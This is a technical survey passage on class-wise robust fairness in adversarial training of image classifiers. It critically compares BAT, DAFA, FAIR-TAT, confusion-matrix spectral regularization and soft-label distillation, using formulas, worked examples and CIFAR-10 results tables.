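$$R_{\text{rob}}(\text{hard})=\Phi\left(-AD+\sqrt{\frac{A^2D^2}{K^2}+q(K)}\right),\qquad A=\frac{2\sqrt d\,K}{K^2-1}$$

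where q(K) is the same function as in Xu and colleagues' model. In the two-dimensional example used for FRL, moving the easy class's centre from −2 to −3 in each coordinate lowers the hard class's robust error from 4.7% to 1.1% and shrinks the gap between the classes from 1.6 to 0.4 points. Neither class has become less spread out.

Real classes behave in a similar way. Lee and colleagues trained networks to tell birds from deer, birds from horses, and birds from trucks, listed here in order of increasing distance between the classes. Birds were more robust when the other class was more distant, and the gap in robustness between the two classes was smaller. Across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, robust accuracy also rose with a class's average distance from the others, but it showed no clear relation to the spread within the class.

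That last result is weaker evidence against explanations based on spread than it looks. Lee and colleagues measured distance and spread in the final layers of a trained TRADES network, and a network that fails to separate two classes will place them close together. The distances may therefore partly result from the confusion they are meant to explain. The experiment with cats and vehicles avoids this problem because it changes the classes directly.

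### BAT's two kinds of unfairness

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways in which attacks treat classes unequally:

- **Source-class unfairness** means that pictures from some classes are easier to attack. The measure is the average number of small attack steps needed to change the network's answer. Classes that need more steps have higher robust accuracy.
- **Target-class unfairness** means that attacked pictures end up in some classes more often than in others. The measure is how far the distribution of answers on attacked pictures is from uniform. The classes that attract more of these answers tend to be less robust themselves.

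BAT addresses the first by stopping each training attack near the decision boundary. It runs PGD for at most ten steps and stops as soon as the network gets the picture wrong. It keeps the last version that the network classified correctly, x^last, and the first version that it misclassified, x^first. The source-class loss for a picture x with label y is

$$L_{\text{source}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(h_\theta(x^{\text{last}}),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta(x)\,\|\,h_\theta(x^{\text{first}})\big)$$

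where CE is the cross-entropy loss. TRADES has the same two terms, but it computes the first on the clean picture and the second on the result of the full attack. In BAT, a cat that gives way after two steps stays close to its original, while a ship that survives all ten steps gets the full perturbation. If the network already misclassifies the clean picture, both versions are simply that picture. The second term is then zero, and only the ordinary loss remains.

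The target-class loss compares the network's outputs with the uniform distribution U, which gives every class the same probability:

$$L_{\text{target}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,h_\theta(x^{\text{last}})\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,h_\theta(x^{\text{first}})\big)$$

The full objective is L_source + αL_target, where α sets the strength of the second part.

Suppose the network gives an attacked image of a cat a probability of 0.40 for cat, 0.52 for dog and 0.01 for each of the other eight classes. The divergence of these probabilities from uniform is 1.54. If the network spreads the 0.60 outside the cat class evenly over the nine wrong classes, the divergence falls to 0.23, and its prediction changes from dog to cat. But the divergence reaches zero only when the probability for cat drops to 0.10. The term therefore discourages confidence in the correct class as well as in the dog class.

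BAT's stated aim is for attacks to have no overall preference among classes, but its loss also pushes the network to be undecided about every picture. If a tenth of the attacked pictures went to each class with complete confidence, attacks would have no overall preference, yet the loss would be very large.

### What each part of BAT contributes

The next table gives error rates in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 at 8/255. All the rows come from Sun and colleagues' experiments.

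| Loss | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.8 | 36.3 | 47.4 | 73.8 |
| Source term only | 15.0 | 28.8 | 47.9 | 73.9 |
| Source term, target term on x^last | 16.7 | 30.8 | 46.1 | 74.5 |
| Source term, target term on x^first | 17.5 | 36.2 | 43.7 | 70.3 |
| Source term, target term on the full attack | 17.5 | 37.2 | 44.1 | 72.8 |
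| Full BAT | 12.9 | 25.9 | 44.5 | 70.3 |
| TRADES loss, both target terms | 16.7 | 40.8 | 48.8 | 77.7 |

(For the source term alone, the paper's clean and boundary errors add up to 46.9%, not the 47.9% it lists.)

The source term lowers the worst-class clean error by 7.5 points compared with TRADES but leaves the worst-class robust error unchanged. The gain in robust fairness comes from the target term on x^first, which gives the same worst-class robust error as full BAT and a slightly lower average. Adding the other half of the target term improves clean accuracy.

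That improvement is hard to explain. Each half of the target term, used alone, raises average clean error from 15.0% to 16.7% or 17.5%, but using both lowers it to 12.9%. Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off between the halves, which would suggest a result somewhere in between. The figures don't include the spread across runs, so it is unclear whether the effect is stable.

On CIFAR-100, BAT lowered worst-class robust error from 97% under TRADES to 94%, and average robust error by 2.0 points. On Imagenette, it lowered worst-class robust error from 81.9% to 80.1%, and average robust error by 0.4 points.

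### BAT under a stronger attack

Lee and colleagues retrained BAT from its published code, using the same network size and training schedule as for their other methods. They tested it with adaptive auto attack, a strong attack that adapts its starting points and stops early on images that seem hard to break. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last five epochs of three runs.

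| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 1 | 87.8 | 74.7 | 43.7 | 16.0 |
| BAT | 86.7 | 72.0 | 45.9 | 17.6 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.0 | 70.6 | 48.6 | 21.1 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 49.8 | 21.3 |

BAT falls between TRADES at β = 1 and TRADES at β = 3 on all four measures. In this test it trades robustness for clean accuracy, as a weaker robustness penalty would, and it does not help the weakest class under attack.

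BAT's original advantage may therefore depend on the attack used to measure it. Its target term flattens the network's confidences, as does hypersphere embedding, a defence whose robustness PGD overstated. The choice of checkpoint could also matter, since the rerun used the checkpoint from the end of training, where robust overfitting is strongest. Either way, BAT's worst-class gains under PGD-20 are poor evidence of robust fairness.

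### Taking weight from the nearest class

DAFA (Distance-Aware Fair Adversarial training) starts from the idea that moving the boundary between a hard class and a close neighbour sacrifices less accuracy than moving its boundary with a distant class. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three Gaussian classes on a line, with A centred at 0, B at 2 and C at −4. Each has a standard deviation of 1, and the boundaries lie halfway between the centres. Class A has an error of 18.1%, of which 15.9 percentage points come from mistaking A for B and 2.3 from mistaking A for C.

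Moving A's boundary with B by 0.09 lowers A's error by 2 points and raises B's by 2.2 points. Getting the same gain from the boundary with C requires a move of 0.78 and raises C's error by 8.8 points. Moving the boundary with the neighbouring class, B, therefore adds less error, but in this example it brings B's error to 18.0%, so B replaces A as the weakest class. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the worst class may change.

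DAFA measures the similarity of classes by pᵢ(j), the average probability that the network gives to class j on attacked pictures of class i. The value pᵢ(i) is the average probability of the right answer, so a low value marks a hard class. For each pair, DAFA takes some weight from the easier class and adds the same amount to the harder one:

$$W_i=1+\lambda\sum_{j\ne i}\Big(\mathbf 1\{p_i(i)<p_j(j)\}\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j)-\mathbf 1\{p_i(i)>p_j(j)\}\,p_j(i)\,p_i(i)\Big)$$

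The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and λ scales the transfers. The size of each transfer depends on the product of how often the network confuses the harder class with the easier one and the easier class's probability of a right answer. DAFA therefore takes more from classes that are similar to the harder class and that the network classifies accurately.

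A three-class example with invented probabilities shows how the transfers work:

| True class | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Probability of truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Truck | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

With λ = 1, a weight of 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.270 moves from dogs to cats, 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 from trucks to cats, and 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.027 from trucks to dogs. The final weights are 1.315 for cats, 0.757 for dogs and 0.928 for trucks. DAFA gives the smallest weight to dogs, the second-hardest class, because the network mistakes cats mainly for dogs. A rule based only on each class's own error would give the smallest weight to trucks.

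The weights enter the TRADES loss in two places:

$$W_y\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le W_y\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta(x),h_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

DAFA multiplies both the loss on the clean picture and the perturbation budget by a weight for each class. In one example, a standard budget of 8/255 becomes 10.5/255 for cats, 6.1/255 for dogs and 7.4/255 for trucks. DAFA uses the same β for all classes because Lee and colleagues, like Wei and colleagues before them, found that a larger β for the worst class lowers clean accuracy without making the class more robust.

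DAFA trains normally for the first 70 of 110 epochs, then computes the class weights once from probabilities that training has already produced and keeps them fixed. It needs no validation set and almost no extra computing time. In a ten-class problem, a very easy class could in principle receive a weight as low as −8, so DAFA clips the weights to keep them above zero.

### DAFA's results

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18, training schedule and attack as in their test of BAT. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the average for the nine classes other than the weakest.

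| Method | Clean, average (%) | Clean, worst class (%) | Robust, average (%) | Robust, worst class (%) | Robust, other nine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.0 | 65.7 | 49.8 | 21.3 | 53.0 |
| FRL | 80.7 | 71.3 | 47.6 | 26.5 | 50.0 |
| CFA | 76.8 | 60.0 | 48.3 | 27.0 | 50.7 |
| WAT | 80.4 | 68.9 | 47.0 | 28.8 | 49.0 |
| DAFA | 81.6 | 67.9 | 49.1 | 30.5 | 51.1 |

DAFA's lead over WAT on the worst class is only 1.7 points, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.3. The methods differ more clearly in how much they lower the other nine classes. Compared with TRADES, DAFA raises the worst class by 9.2 points and lowers the others by 1.9 on average, while WAT raises the worst class by 7.5 points and lowers the others by 4.0.

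The shared schedule suits CFA badly, as its clean accuracy shows. When both methods used CFA's own schedule and its weight averaging, which skips unfair epochs, DAFA reached 30.5% on the worst class and 50.1% on average, while CFA reached 27.6% and 50.8%. Most of CFA's gain in this rerun came from skipping epochs, since its class budgets and β reached only 23.2% on the worst class with ordinary averaging.

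DAFA raised worst-class robust accuracy from 26.2% to 34.2% on a 28-layer wide residual network and lowered the average from 54.0% to 53.0%. Gains on harder datasets were smaller. On STL-10, which has ten classes but only 5,000 training images, the worst class rose from 7.7% to 10.7%, while the average fell from 31.4% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-100, the worst class rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, which is about one more correct prediction on the 100 test images in that class.

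Larger weight transfers help only up to a point. On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 1 to 1.5 increased worst-class accuracy under attack from 30.5% to 32.0% but lowered worst-class clean accuracy from 67.9% to 64.5%. At λ = 2, worst-class accuracy under attack fell to 29.3%, perhaps because the classes whose weight was reduced had become the weak ones.

Lee and colleagues grouped the classes into animals and vehicles and compared DAFA with FRL to show where DAFA's gains come from. DAFA restricts the animals more and the vehicles less than FRL does, and it improved accuracy on cats more while keeping average accuracy higher. This is consistent with the idea that neighbouring classes matter most, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing which classes to restrict, because FRL also fine-tunes a finished network and adjusts its weights and budgets by different rules.

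A variant of DAFA raises further doubt about how much class similarity matters. It replaces the predicted probabilities with the similarity between the classes' average features inside the network. Lee and colleagues note that these similarities varied little from pair to pair, so the transfers must have depended mainly on which class was harder. Even so, the worst class reached 29.6%, within the spread of ordinary DAFA's 30.5%. Much of the gain may therefore come from identifying the hard classes, and less from identifying which classes they resemble. The paper does not include a direct test, which would give every pair the same similarity and leave everything else unchanged.

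### When larger budgets help hard classes

DAFA also helps explain why earlier papers disagreed about the budgets of hard classes. Lee and colleagues tested the loss weights and class budgets separately, first with TRADES and then with PGD training. The figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, again under adaptive auto attack.

| Parts in use | TRADES, average | TRADES, worst class | PGD training, average | PGD training, worst class |
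|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 21.3 | 48.7 | 18.3 |
| Loss weights | 49.4 | 28.1 | 48.5 | 25.5 |
| Class budgets | 49.5 | 23.6 | 48.9 | 15.2 |
| Both | 49.1 | 30.5 | 48.0 | 21.8 |

The loss weights account for most of the improvement in both cases. The larger budgets for hard classes raise the result by 2.3 points with TRADES but lower it by 3.0 points with PGD training, where they also reduce worst-class clean accuracy from 64.6% to 54.9%.

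The likely reason is that TRADES trains on both clean and attacked pictures, while PGD training uses only attacked ones. With a large budget, attacked cats lie far from clean cats, and the PGD loss doesn't keep the region around the clean cats assigned to the cat class, so the network can assign it to another class. In a network that separated only birds from cats, there was no third class to assign it to, and the class with the larger budget did better even under PGD training.

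To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues trained the network on random points along the line from each clean picture to its attacked version, so it also learned from pictures close to the clean ones. With this change, larger budgets for hard classes raised worst-class robust accuracy by about 2 points instead of lowering it.

CFA's results fit this account, since its smaller budgets for hard classes helped the worst class more in PGD training than in TRADES. Whether to raise or lower a hard class's budget seems to depend on whether training includes clean images. That would reconcile CFA with FRL's Remargin, which raises budgets but keeps a separate loss on clean images.

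### Attacks aimed at the classes that attract errors

DAFA and BAT use ordinary attacks, which push a picture towards whatever wrong answer is easiest to reach. Fair Targeted Adversarial Training, introduced in *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024), instead picks a wrong class for each training picture in advance and alters the picture to make the network give that answer. The network then learns to give the right answer anyway.

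FAIR-TAT chooses targets by the class false positive score, the share of all errors in which the network wrongly answers with class c:

$$S(c)=\frac{\big|\{i:\ h_\theta(x_i)=c,\ y_i\ne c\}\big|}{\big|\{i:\ h_\theta(x_i)\ne y_i\}\big|}$$

If a network makes 1,000 errors, predicting cat in 250 of them and ship in 50, the scores for cat and ship are 0.25 and 0.05. The method then targets cat five times as often as ship. It updates the scores during training and never targets a picture's true class. It also sets class budgets with CFA's formula, so the network trains on smaller perturbations for hard classes.

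These scores contain information that a class's own accuracy does not. In publicly available robust CIFAR-10 models, Medi and colleagues found that many wrong predictions were "cat", as expected, but "airplane" was also common, although airplanes are fairly robust. A weight based on the accuracy of airplanes would not reflect how often other classes are mistaken for them.

The scores still omit part of the confusion matrix, because they show which classes images are misclassified as but not which classes those images come from. A truck image and a dog image are nearly equally likely to have cat as their target, even though the dog is far more likely to be mistaken for a cat. DAFA, by contrast, treats each pair of classes separately.

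Medi and colleagues explain the benefit with two similar classes and a third, distant one. Ordinary attacks push the similar classes only towards each other, so the network learns to protect the distant class at their expense. Targeted attacks also push some pictures from the similar classes towards the distant one. This argument supports targeted attacks in general, but not choosing targets by false positives, because that sends fewer pictures towards the distant class than choosing them at random would.

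The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent for a PreAct-ResNet18, with robust accuracy measured by PGD.

| Training method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.5 | 67.3 | 47.9 | 19.6 |
| PGD training, FAIR-TAT | 85.6 | 73.7 | 46.7 | 19.7 |
| TRADES | 81.9 | 62.9 | 53.1 | 24.3 |
| TRADES, FAIR-TAT | 81.7 | 68.1 | 51.9 | 26.2 |
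| TRADES, CFA | 82.3 | 65.4 | 53.7 | 25.2 |
| TRADES, CFA, FAIR-TAT | 82.1 | 68.6 | 53.1 | 26.9 |
| Friendly Adversarial Training | 84.9 | 68.5 | 48.1 | 18.7 |
| Friendly Adversarial Training, FAIR-TAT | 86.6 | 77.2 | 46.1 | 22.7 |

Worst-class clean accuracy improves the most, by 3.2 to 8.7 points. Worst-class robust accuracy rises by 4.0 points with Friendly Adversarial Training but by less than 2 in the other three cases, and average robust accuracy falls in all four. One explanation is that targeted attacks are weaker. An image of a truck pushed towards the cat class may not reach it within the perturbation budget, so the network trains on fewer damaging examples. The gains with TRADES are not much larger than the variation between runs that Lee and colleagues found for their TRADES baseline.

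On CIFAR-100, adding FAIR-TAT to TRADES raised average robust accuracy from 28.2% to 29.4% and worst-class accuracy from 2.0% to 8.9%. No other method covered so far comes close to that worst-class gain on CIFAR-100, so the result deserves an independent test with a stronger attack. At least one entry in the same table is doubtful. It shows average robust accuracy falling from 28.2% to 16.0% when the TRADES network's weights are averaged, even though clean accuracy and worst-class accuracy both rise.

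Comparisons with other fairness methods in the same table also need care. FRL's clean accuracies exactly match those in Wei and colleagues' paper, and its robust accuracies are within a point of the AutoAttack scores there. Medi and colleagues may therefore be comparing FRL's results under AutoAttack with their own under PGD, which would make FRL look worse. Their figure for BAT's worst class, 22.1%, is again below the one for TRADES.

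More recent methods also use differences between classes under attack. TRIX (2025) mixes attack types according to each class's strength. For long-tailed training data, Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing (2026) sets class weights and β from the confusion matrix under attack.

### Differences within a class

The results for DAFA suggest that a weight based only on a class's own error can help the weakest class, but harms the others more than necessary because it takes too much from classes that have little to do with the problem. Taking similarity into account reduces this harm, although the variant based on network features leaves it unclear how much of the reduction comes from similarity itself.

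The similarity between two classes does not show which pictures the network confuses. In the three-class example, the network gives dog an average probability of 0.45 on pictures of cats. This could be because every cat looks somewhat like a dog, or because the network gives half of the cats a probability of 0.80 for dog and the other half 0.10. In both cases, DAFA gives every cat the same weight of 1.315 and the same budget, so cats that the network rarely confuses with dogs receive as much extra weight as those it often does.

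FAIR-TAT picks a target for each image, but bases the choice on errors across the whole dataset, not on what the image resembles. BAT comes closest to treating images individually. Although Sun and colleagues describe its source term as balancing classes, the algorithm stops the attack on each image when the network's prediction changes, without using any class average. It then applies the same α and β to every image.

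DAFA's averages also come from training images. By the time DAFA computes them, the network has trained on those images 70 times and may confuse them less often than new images, or with different classes.

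## Why class weights that work on training data help less on test data

A class weight acts only through the training images of its class, so it can make the network resist attacks on those images without making it resist attacks on new images from that class. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* reports such a mismatch and argues that it limits methods that weight classes explicitly, such as FRL, WAT and FAAL.

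### Class-wise robustness on training and test images

The evidence comes from a wide residual network (WRN-28-10) adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Each class has one robust accuracy under AutoAttack on the training images and another on the test images. The least robust class on the training images was not the least robust on the test images. The paper compares the two sets of ten accuracies by their covariance and by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of class pairs in the same order on both sets minus the share in the opposite order. Fine-tuning with FRL or FAAL made the two sets match less closely, while fine-tuning with the paper's own method left a closer match than either.

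The covariance and the rank correlation can both fall for reasons unrelated to overfitting. If a method halves every class's distance from the average on both the training and test sets, the covariance drops to a quarter, even though the two sets match as well as before. The rank correlation becomes noisier as classes become more equal, because small chance differences then decide their order. Even in Xu and colleagues' PGD-trained network, trucks and ships are only 1.5 points apart, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 test images per class.

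Greater equality between classes probably does not explain all of the difference between the methods. On a slightly larger network, the gap between the best and worst classes on test data was 40.3 points after FRL, 42.1 after FAAL with weight perturbation and 42.2 after the paper's own method. The mismatch is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it comes from ten classes of one dataset.

FAAL sets its class weights by robustness on training data, while FRL and WAT measure class errors on held-out images, although the paper describes all three as using training data. Held-out images can stop a method from favouring the wrong class, but the extra weight on the right class can still lead the network to memorise that class's training images.

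Example-level weighting is exposed to both problems. A method can estimate the network's error on cats from cat pictures that were not used in training, but it has to judge each training picture by the behaviour of a network that has already trained on it.

### Why weights fade when a network fits its data

A weight multiplies a loss, so it has little effect once that loss is close to zero. In *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton (2019) used very unequal class weights to train ordinary networks to tell cats from dogs. The weights changed the networks' answers early in training, but this effect faded as training continued. Weight decay and batch normalisation restored some of the effect, but dropout did not.

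The logistic loss shows why. Let m be the margin, here the network's raw score for the true class minus its score for the other class. For a confidently classified example the loss is close to e⁻ᵐ, and multiplying it by a weight w gives

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by 2.3. That is almost half of a margin of 5, but only 2.3% of a margin of 100. If the network can separate all its training examples, training keeps raising the margins, so the weights matter less and less.

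Runtian Zhai and colleagues (2022) generalised this result in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, where ERM means ordinary training on the average loss. They proved that in linear models and very wide networks, reweighting leads to essentially the same solution as ordinary training, even when the weights change during training, provided that they settle at positive values. The theorem applies to weights on individual examples as well as class weights. It does not cover weights of exactly zero, because an example with zero weight no longer constrains the network, and removing it can change the solution.

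Shiori Sagawa and colleagues found both effects in experiments with groups of images instead of classes. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), they trained large networks on the worst group's loss, much as WAT and FAAL do with classes. The networks fitted every group's training images but still did badly on new images from the weakest group. The method worked when they added strong weight decay or stopped training early. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), discarding images from the majority groups helped in cases where giving more weight to the minority groups failed.

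Adversarially trained networks seldom fit their training data this well. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* reports that a PGD-trained PreAct-ResNet18 had 47.4% robust accuracy on test images under AutoAttack and 7.5 points more on training images, so it still failed on about 45% of the training images. The weights still matter for those images, which is consistent with the large gains from WAT and FAAL. The theory is more relevant to larger networks and late in training, when robust overfitting sets in.

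When the classes overlap, weights can instead have too much effect. In *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, Wentao Wang and colleagues (2021) studied data with many images of some classes and few of others. Giving the rare classes extra weight sharply reduced performance on the common ones, much more than it did in ordinary training, and a good weight was hard to find. They traced this to poor separation between the classes and proposed training the network to keep the classes' features further apart.

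Two Gaussian classes on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1, show the same effect. When their centres are 4 apart, both classes have an error of 2.3%, and tripling the weight of one lowers its error to 1.1% and raises the other's to 4.2%. When the centres are 2 apart, both errors start at 15.9%, and the same change lowers one to 6.1% and raises the other to 32.6%. An attack brings the centres closer together, so adversarial training makes the trade-off worse. Weighting individual examples can cause the same trade-off if it favours the cats that most resemble dogs, because those lie where the classes overlap.

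### The spectral norm of the confusion matrix

*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* replaces class weights with a penalty on the robust confusion matrix. Its columns stand for true classes and its rows for predicted ones, and its diagonal is zero because it records only errors. Suppose the network mistakes 60% of attacked cats for dogs and 30% of attacked dogs for cats. With cats first and dogs second, the matrix is

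$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.3\\0.6&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The largest column sum, written ‖M‖₁, is the worst-class robust error, here 0.6. The spectral norm ‖M‖₂ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It is also 0.6, because the two norms are always equal with two classes.

With more classes, the spectral norm also depends on which wrong classes the network predicts. Take three classes, each with a robust error of 0.6. If every class's errors divide evenly between the other two, the spectral norm is 0.6. If the network mistakes cats only for dogs, and both dogs and trucks only for cats, the norm rises to 0.85, although each class's error is still 0.6. The penalty therefore discourages the network from concentrating its wrong predictions in one class, as BAT and FAIR-TAT also try to do.

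The theoretical case for the penalty is a bound on the worst-class robust error on new data:

$$\|M_{\text{new}}\|_1\le\nu\,\|M_{\text{train}}^{\gamma}\|_2+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\nu^2C}{(n_{\min}-8C)\,\gamma^2}\Big[\Phi+\ln\frac{L\,n_{\min}}{\delta}\Big]}\right)$$

Here C is the number of classes, n_min the size of the smallest class in the training data, L the number of layers, and δ the probability that the bound fails. The training matrix also counts correct answers as errors when they lead the runner-up by no more than the margin γ. Φ grows with the depth and width of the network and the size of its weights.

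The factor ν converts one norm into the other. With C classes it can be as large as √C, which is about 3.2 for ten classes, but it never exceeded 1.16 in a million randomly generated confusion matrices. Real matrices may not resemble random ones, and ν has to be 3 if only one of ten classes has errors and those errors are divided evenly among the other nine.

The bound is too loose to guarantee anything for the networks in the experiments. One part of Φ is L²h ln(Lh), where h is the number of units per layer. For 18 layers of 512 units, this is about 1.5 million. On CIFAR-10 that makes the second term about 55 before the other factors are included, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The second term is infinite at γ = 0, the value used in many of the experiments. The first term also comes from training data, so the bound gives no reason to expect the spectral norm to carry over to test data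 better than class weights do.

### The penalty as a set of weights

Like FRL, the method trains on a substitute loss in place of error counts. It computes the confusion matrix once per epoch and finds the vectors u and v that belong to its largest stretch. The product uᵢvⱼ shows how much the spectral norm would grow if more images of class j ended up in class i. If the substitute is the cross-entropy loss and the classes have equal sizes, an attacked image of class j that the network assigns to class i has a total weight of

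$$1+\alpha\,C\,u_iv_j$$

where α is the strength of the penalty. At γ = 0, correctly classified images keep a weight of 1. (As printed, the substitute is a Kullback-Leibler divergence that is infinite for ordinary labels. Reversing its order gives the cross-entropy.)

In the two-class example with α = 0.3, the product is 1 for cats mistaken for dogs and 0 for dogs mistaken for cats. The misclassified cats get a weight of 1.6, and all other images keep a weight of 1. So the method reweights the training data by the kind of error, not by class alone. Two cats can have different weights, so the method is partway between class-level and example-level weighting.

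### Spectral regularization against class weights

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) under AutoAttack after fine-tuning two WRN-34-10 networks, one initially trained with TRADES and the other with TRADES plus weight perturbation.

| Fine-tuning method | Epochs | From TRADES, average | From TRADES, worst class | With weight perturbation, average | With weight perturbation, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
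| None | – | 52.5 | 23.2 | 56.2 | 25.8 |
| FRL, both, 5-point thresholds | 80 | 50.0 | 35.4 | 46.5 | 27.7 |
| FAAL | 2 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 49.9 | 30.6 |
| FAAL with weight perturbation | 2 | 52.5 | 35.4 | 53.9 | 37.0 |
| Spectral penalty, γ = 0 | 2 | 53.5 | 36.3 | 54.7 | 37.0 |
| Spectral penalty, γ = 0.1 | 2 | 53.4 | 35.6 | 54.5 | 37.6 |

The spectral penalty beats the best version of FAAL by at most 0.9 points on the worst class and by about one point or less on average. These small margins suggest that the mismatch between training and test data does not badly hurt explicit reweighting, since a method that avoids the mismatch should otherwise win by more.

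Training a PreAct-ResNet18 from scratch gave similar results. With γ = 0, the model trained with the penalty reached 33.8% on the worst class and 49.9% on average, while FAAL with PGD training reached 33.7% and 49.1%. With γ = 0.1, the worst-class figure was 34.9%. The figures for the other methods match those that Zhang and colleagues published, so this comparison mixes runs from two groups.

The result also depends heavily on α. The worst class reached 24.4% at α = 0.2, 33.8% at 0.3 and 30.1% at 0.4, while the average changed by less than a percentage point. The paper uses 0.3, a value chosen from these scores, which are also its final test results, so tuning on test data could account for some of the method's lead.

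More training data may improve accuracy on the weakest class as much as any of these methods. A WRN-28-10 trained with a million images from a generative model had a worst-class accuracy of 33.8% and an average of 61.0% before any fairness method. Its training recipe differs from TRADES in other ways, so not all of the improvement over the networks in the table comes from the data. Fine-tuning with the penalty still raised its worst-class accuracy to 36.3% at γ = 0 and 37.8% at γ = 0.1, with little or no loss in the average.

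*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to classifiers that average their answers over random noise, which makes it possible to prove that small perturbations cannot change those answers. It penalizes the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix.

### Softer labels for easy classes

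Changing the labels avoids one weakness of class weights. If a network can fit every example, the weighted loss has the same minimum whatever the positive weights are, but changing a label moves the minimum. An ordinary label gives the true class a probability of 1, while a soft label might give it 0.8 and divide the rest among the other classes, so that the loss is lowest when the network is 80% confident in the true class.

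In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) first tested fixed soft labels on CIFAR-10. When they lowered the true class's probability by 0.2 in every label, a ResNet-18 had robust accuracies of 24.2% and 30.9% under PGD on its two hardest classes. Lowering it by 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones raised these accuracies to 30.2% and 39.1%. Average robust accuracy also rose, from 52.1% to 52.4%.

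The full method, Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (ABSLD), trains a small "student" network using the output probabilities of a larger, already robust "teacher" as labels. ABSLD divides the teacher's raw scores by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 sharpens the label, and one above 1 softens it. If the teacher gives an image 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for deer at τ = 1, the cat probability becomes 0.78 at τ = 0.5 and 0.39 at τ = 5, the usual limits for τ.

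After each epoch, ABSLD updates the temperature of every class k by

$$\tau_k\leftarrow\tau_k-\eta_\tau\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j|R_j-\bar R|}$$

where Rₖ is the student's average cross-entropy loss on attacked training images of class k, R̄ is the mean over classes, and the step size η_τ starts at 0.1. With class losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2, temperatures that start at 1 become 1.07, 1.03 and 0.90. Hard classes get sharper labels and easy classes softer ones. A second set of temperatures, updated in the same way from the losses on clean images, sets the labels for those images.

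Because the rule divides by the largest deviation, the class that deviates most always moves by the full step, even when the classes are nearly equal. If the pattern of losses and the step size stayed the same, the hard class in the example would reach the lower limit after five epochs of a 300-epoch run. However, fixing the temperatures at the limits from the start gave only 24.4% accuracy on the worst class under AutoAttack, compared with 31.0% for the adaptive rule.

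The rule still relies on training losses, so it can misjudge which classes are hard on new images. Zhao and colleagues argue that adjusting labels leads to less overfitting than adjusting weights and budgets. In their CIFAR-10 comparison after 200 and 300 epochs, the gap between training and test loss was smaller with adjusted labels for every class. They call weights and budgets "sample-based", but they mean values set for whole classes, so the comparison does not test weighting individual examples.

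The loss gap is also a poor measure here, because soft labels shrink it by making the network less confident. Suppose a two-class network is right on 90% of training images and 60% of test images. If it always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.99, the gap in cross-entropy is 1.38. At a probability of 0.80, the gap falls to 0.42, but the accuracy gap is still 30 points.

### How much the labels contribute

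The next table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. All rows come from Zhao and colleagues, who chose checkpoints by the mean of average robust accuracy and worst-class robust accuracy. They built ABSLD on a distillation method called RSLAD, and Fair-RSLAD is RSLAD with class weights.

| Method | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.2 | 25.9 |
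| WAT | 46.0 | 29.5 |
| DAFA | 48.1 | 29.0 |
| Equal label smoothing, no teacher | 47.2 | 18.0 |
| Class-specific smoothing, no teacher | 46.1 | 25.7 |
| RSLAD | 51.3 | 25.5 |
| Fair-RSLAD | 50.7 | 25.4 |
| ABSLD | 50.3 | 31.0 |
| ABSLD with class weights | 50.0 | 31.8 |
| ABSLD with class weights and budgets | 49.2 | 35.0 |

Class-specific temperatures raise worst-class accuracy by 5.5 points over RSLAD and lower average accuracy by one point. RSLAD's average is already higher than those of WAT and DAFA, so ABSLD's advantage over them on average accuracy comes from distillation. Without a teacher, class-specific labels raise worst-class accuracy by 7.7 points, but it remains below WAT's. Adding class weights and larger perturbation budgets to ABSLD raises worst-class accuracy by another 4.0 points, so class-specific labels do not make the older methods redundant. Most of that gain comes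 from the budgets, and the weights in Fair-RSLAD had no effect on the worst class. ABSLD also trains on clean images, and Lee and colleagues found that larger budgets help hard classes under that condition.

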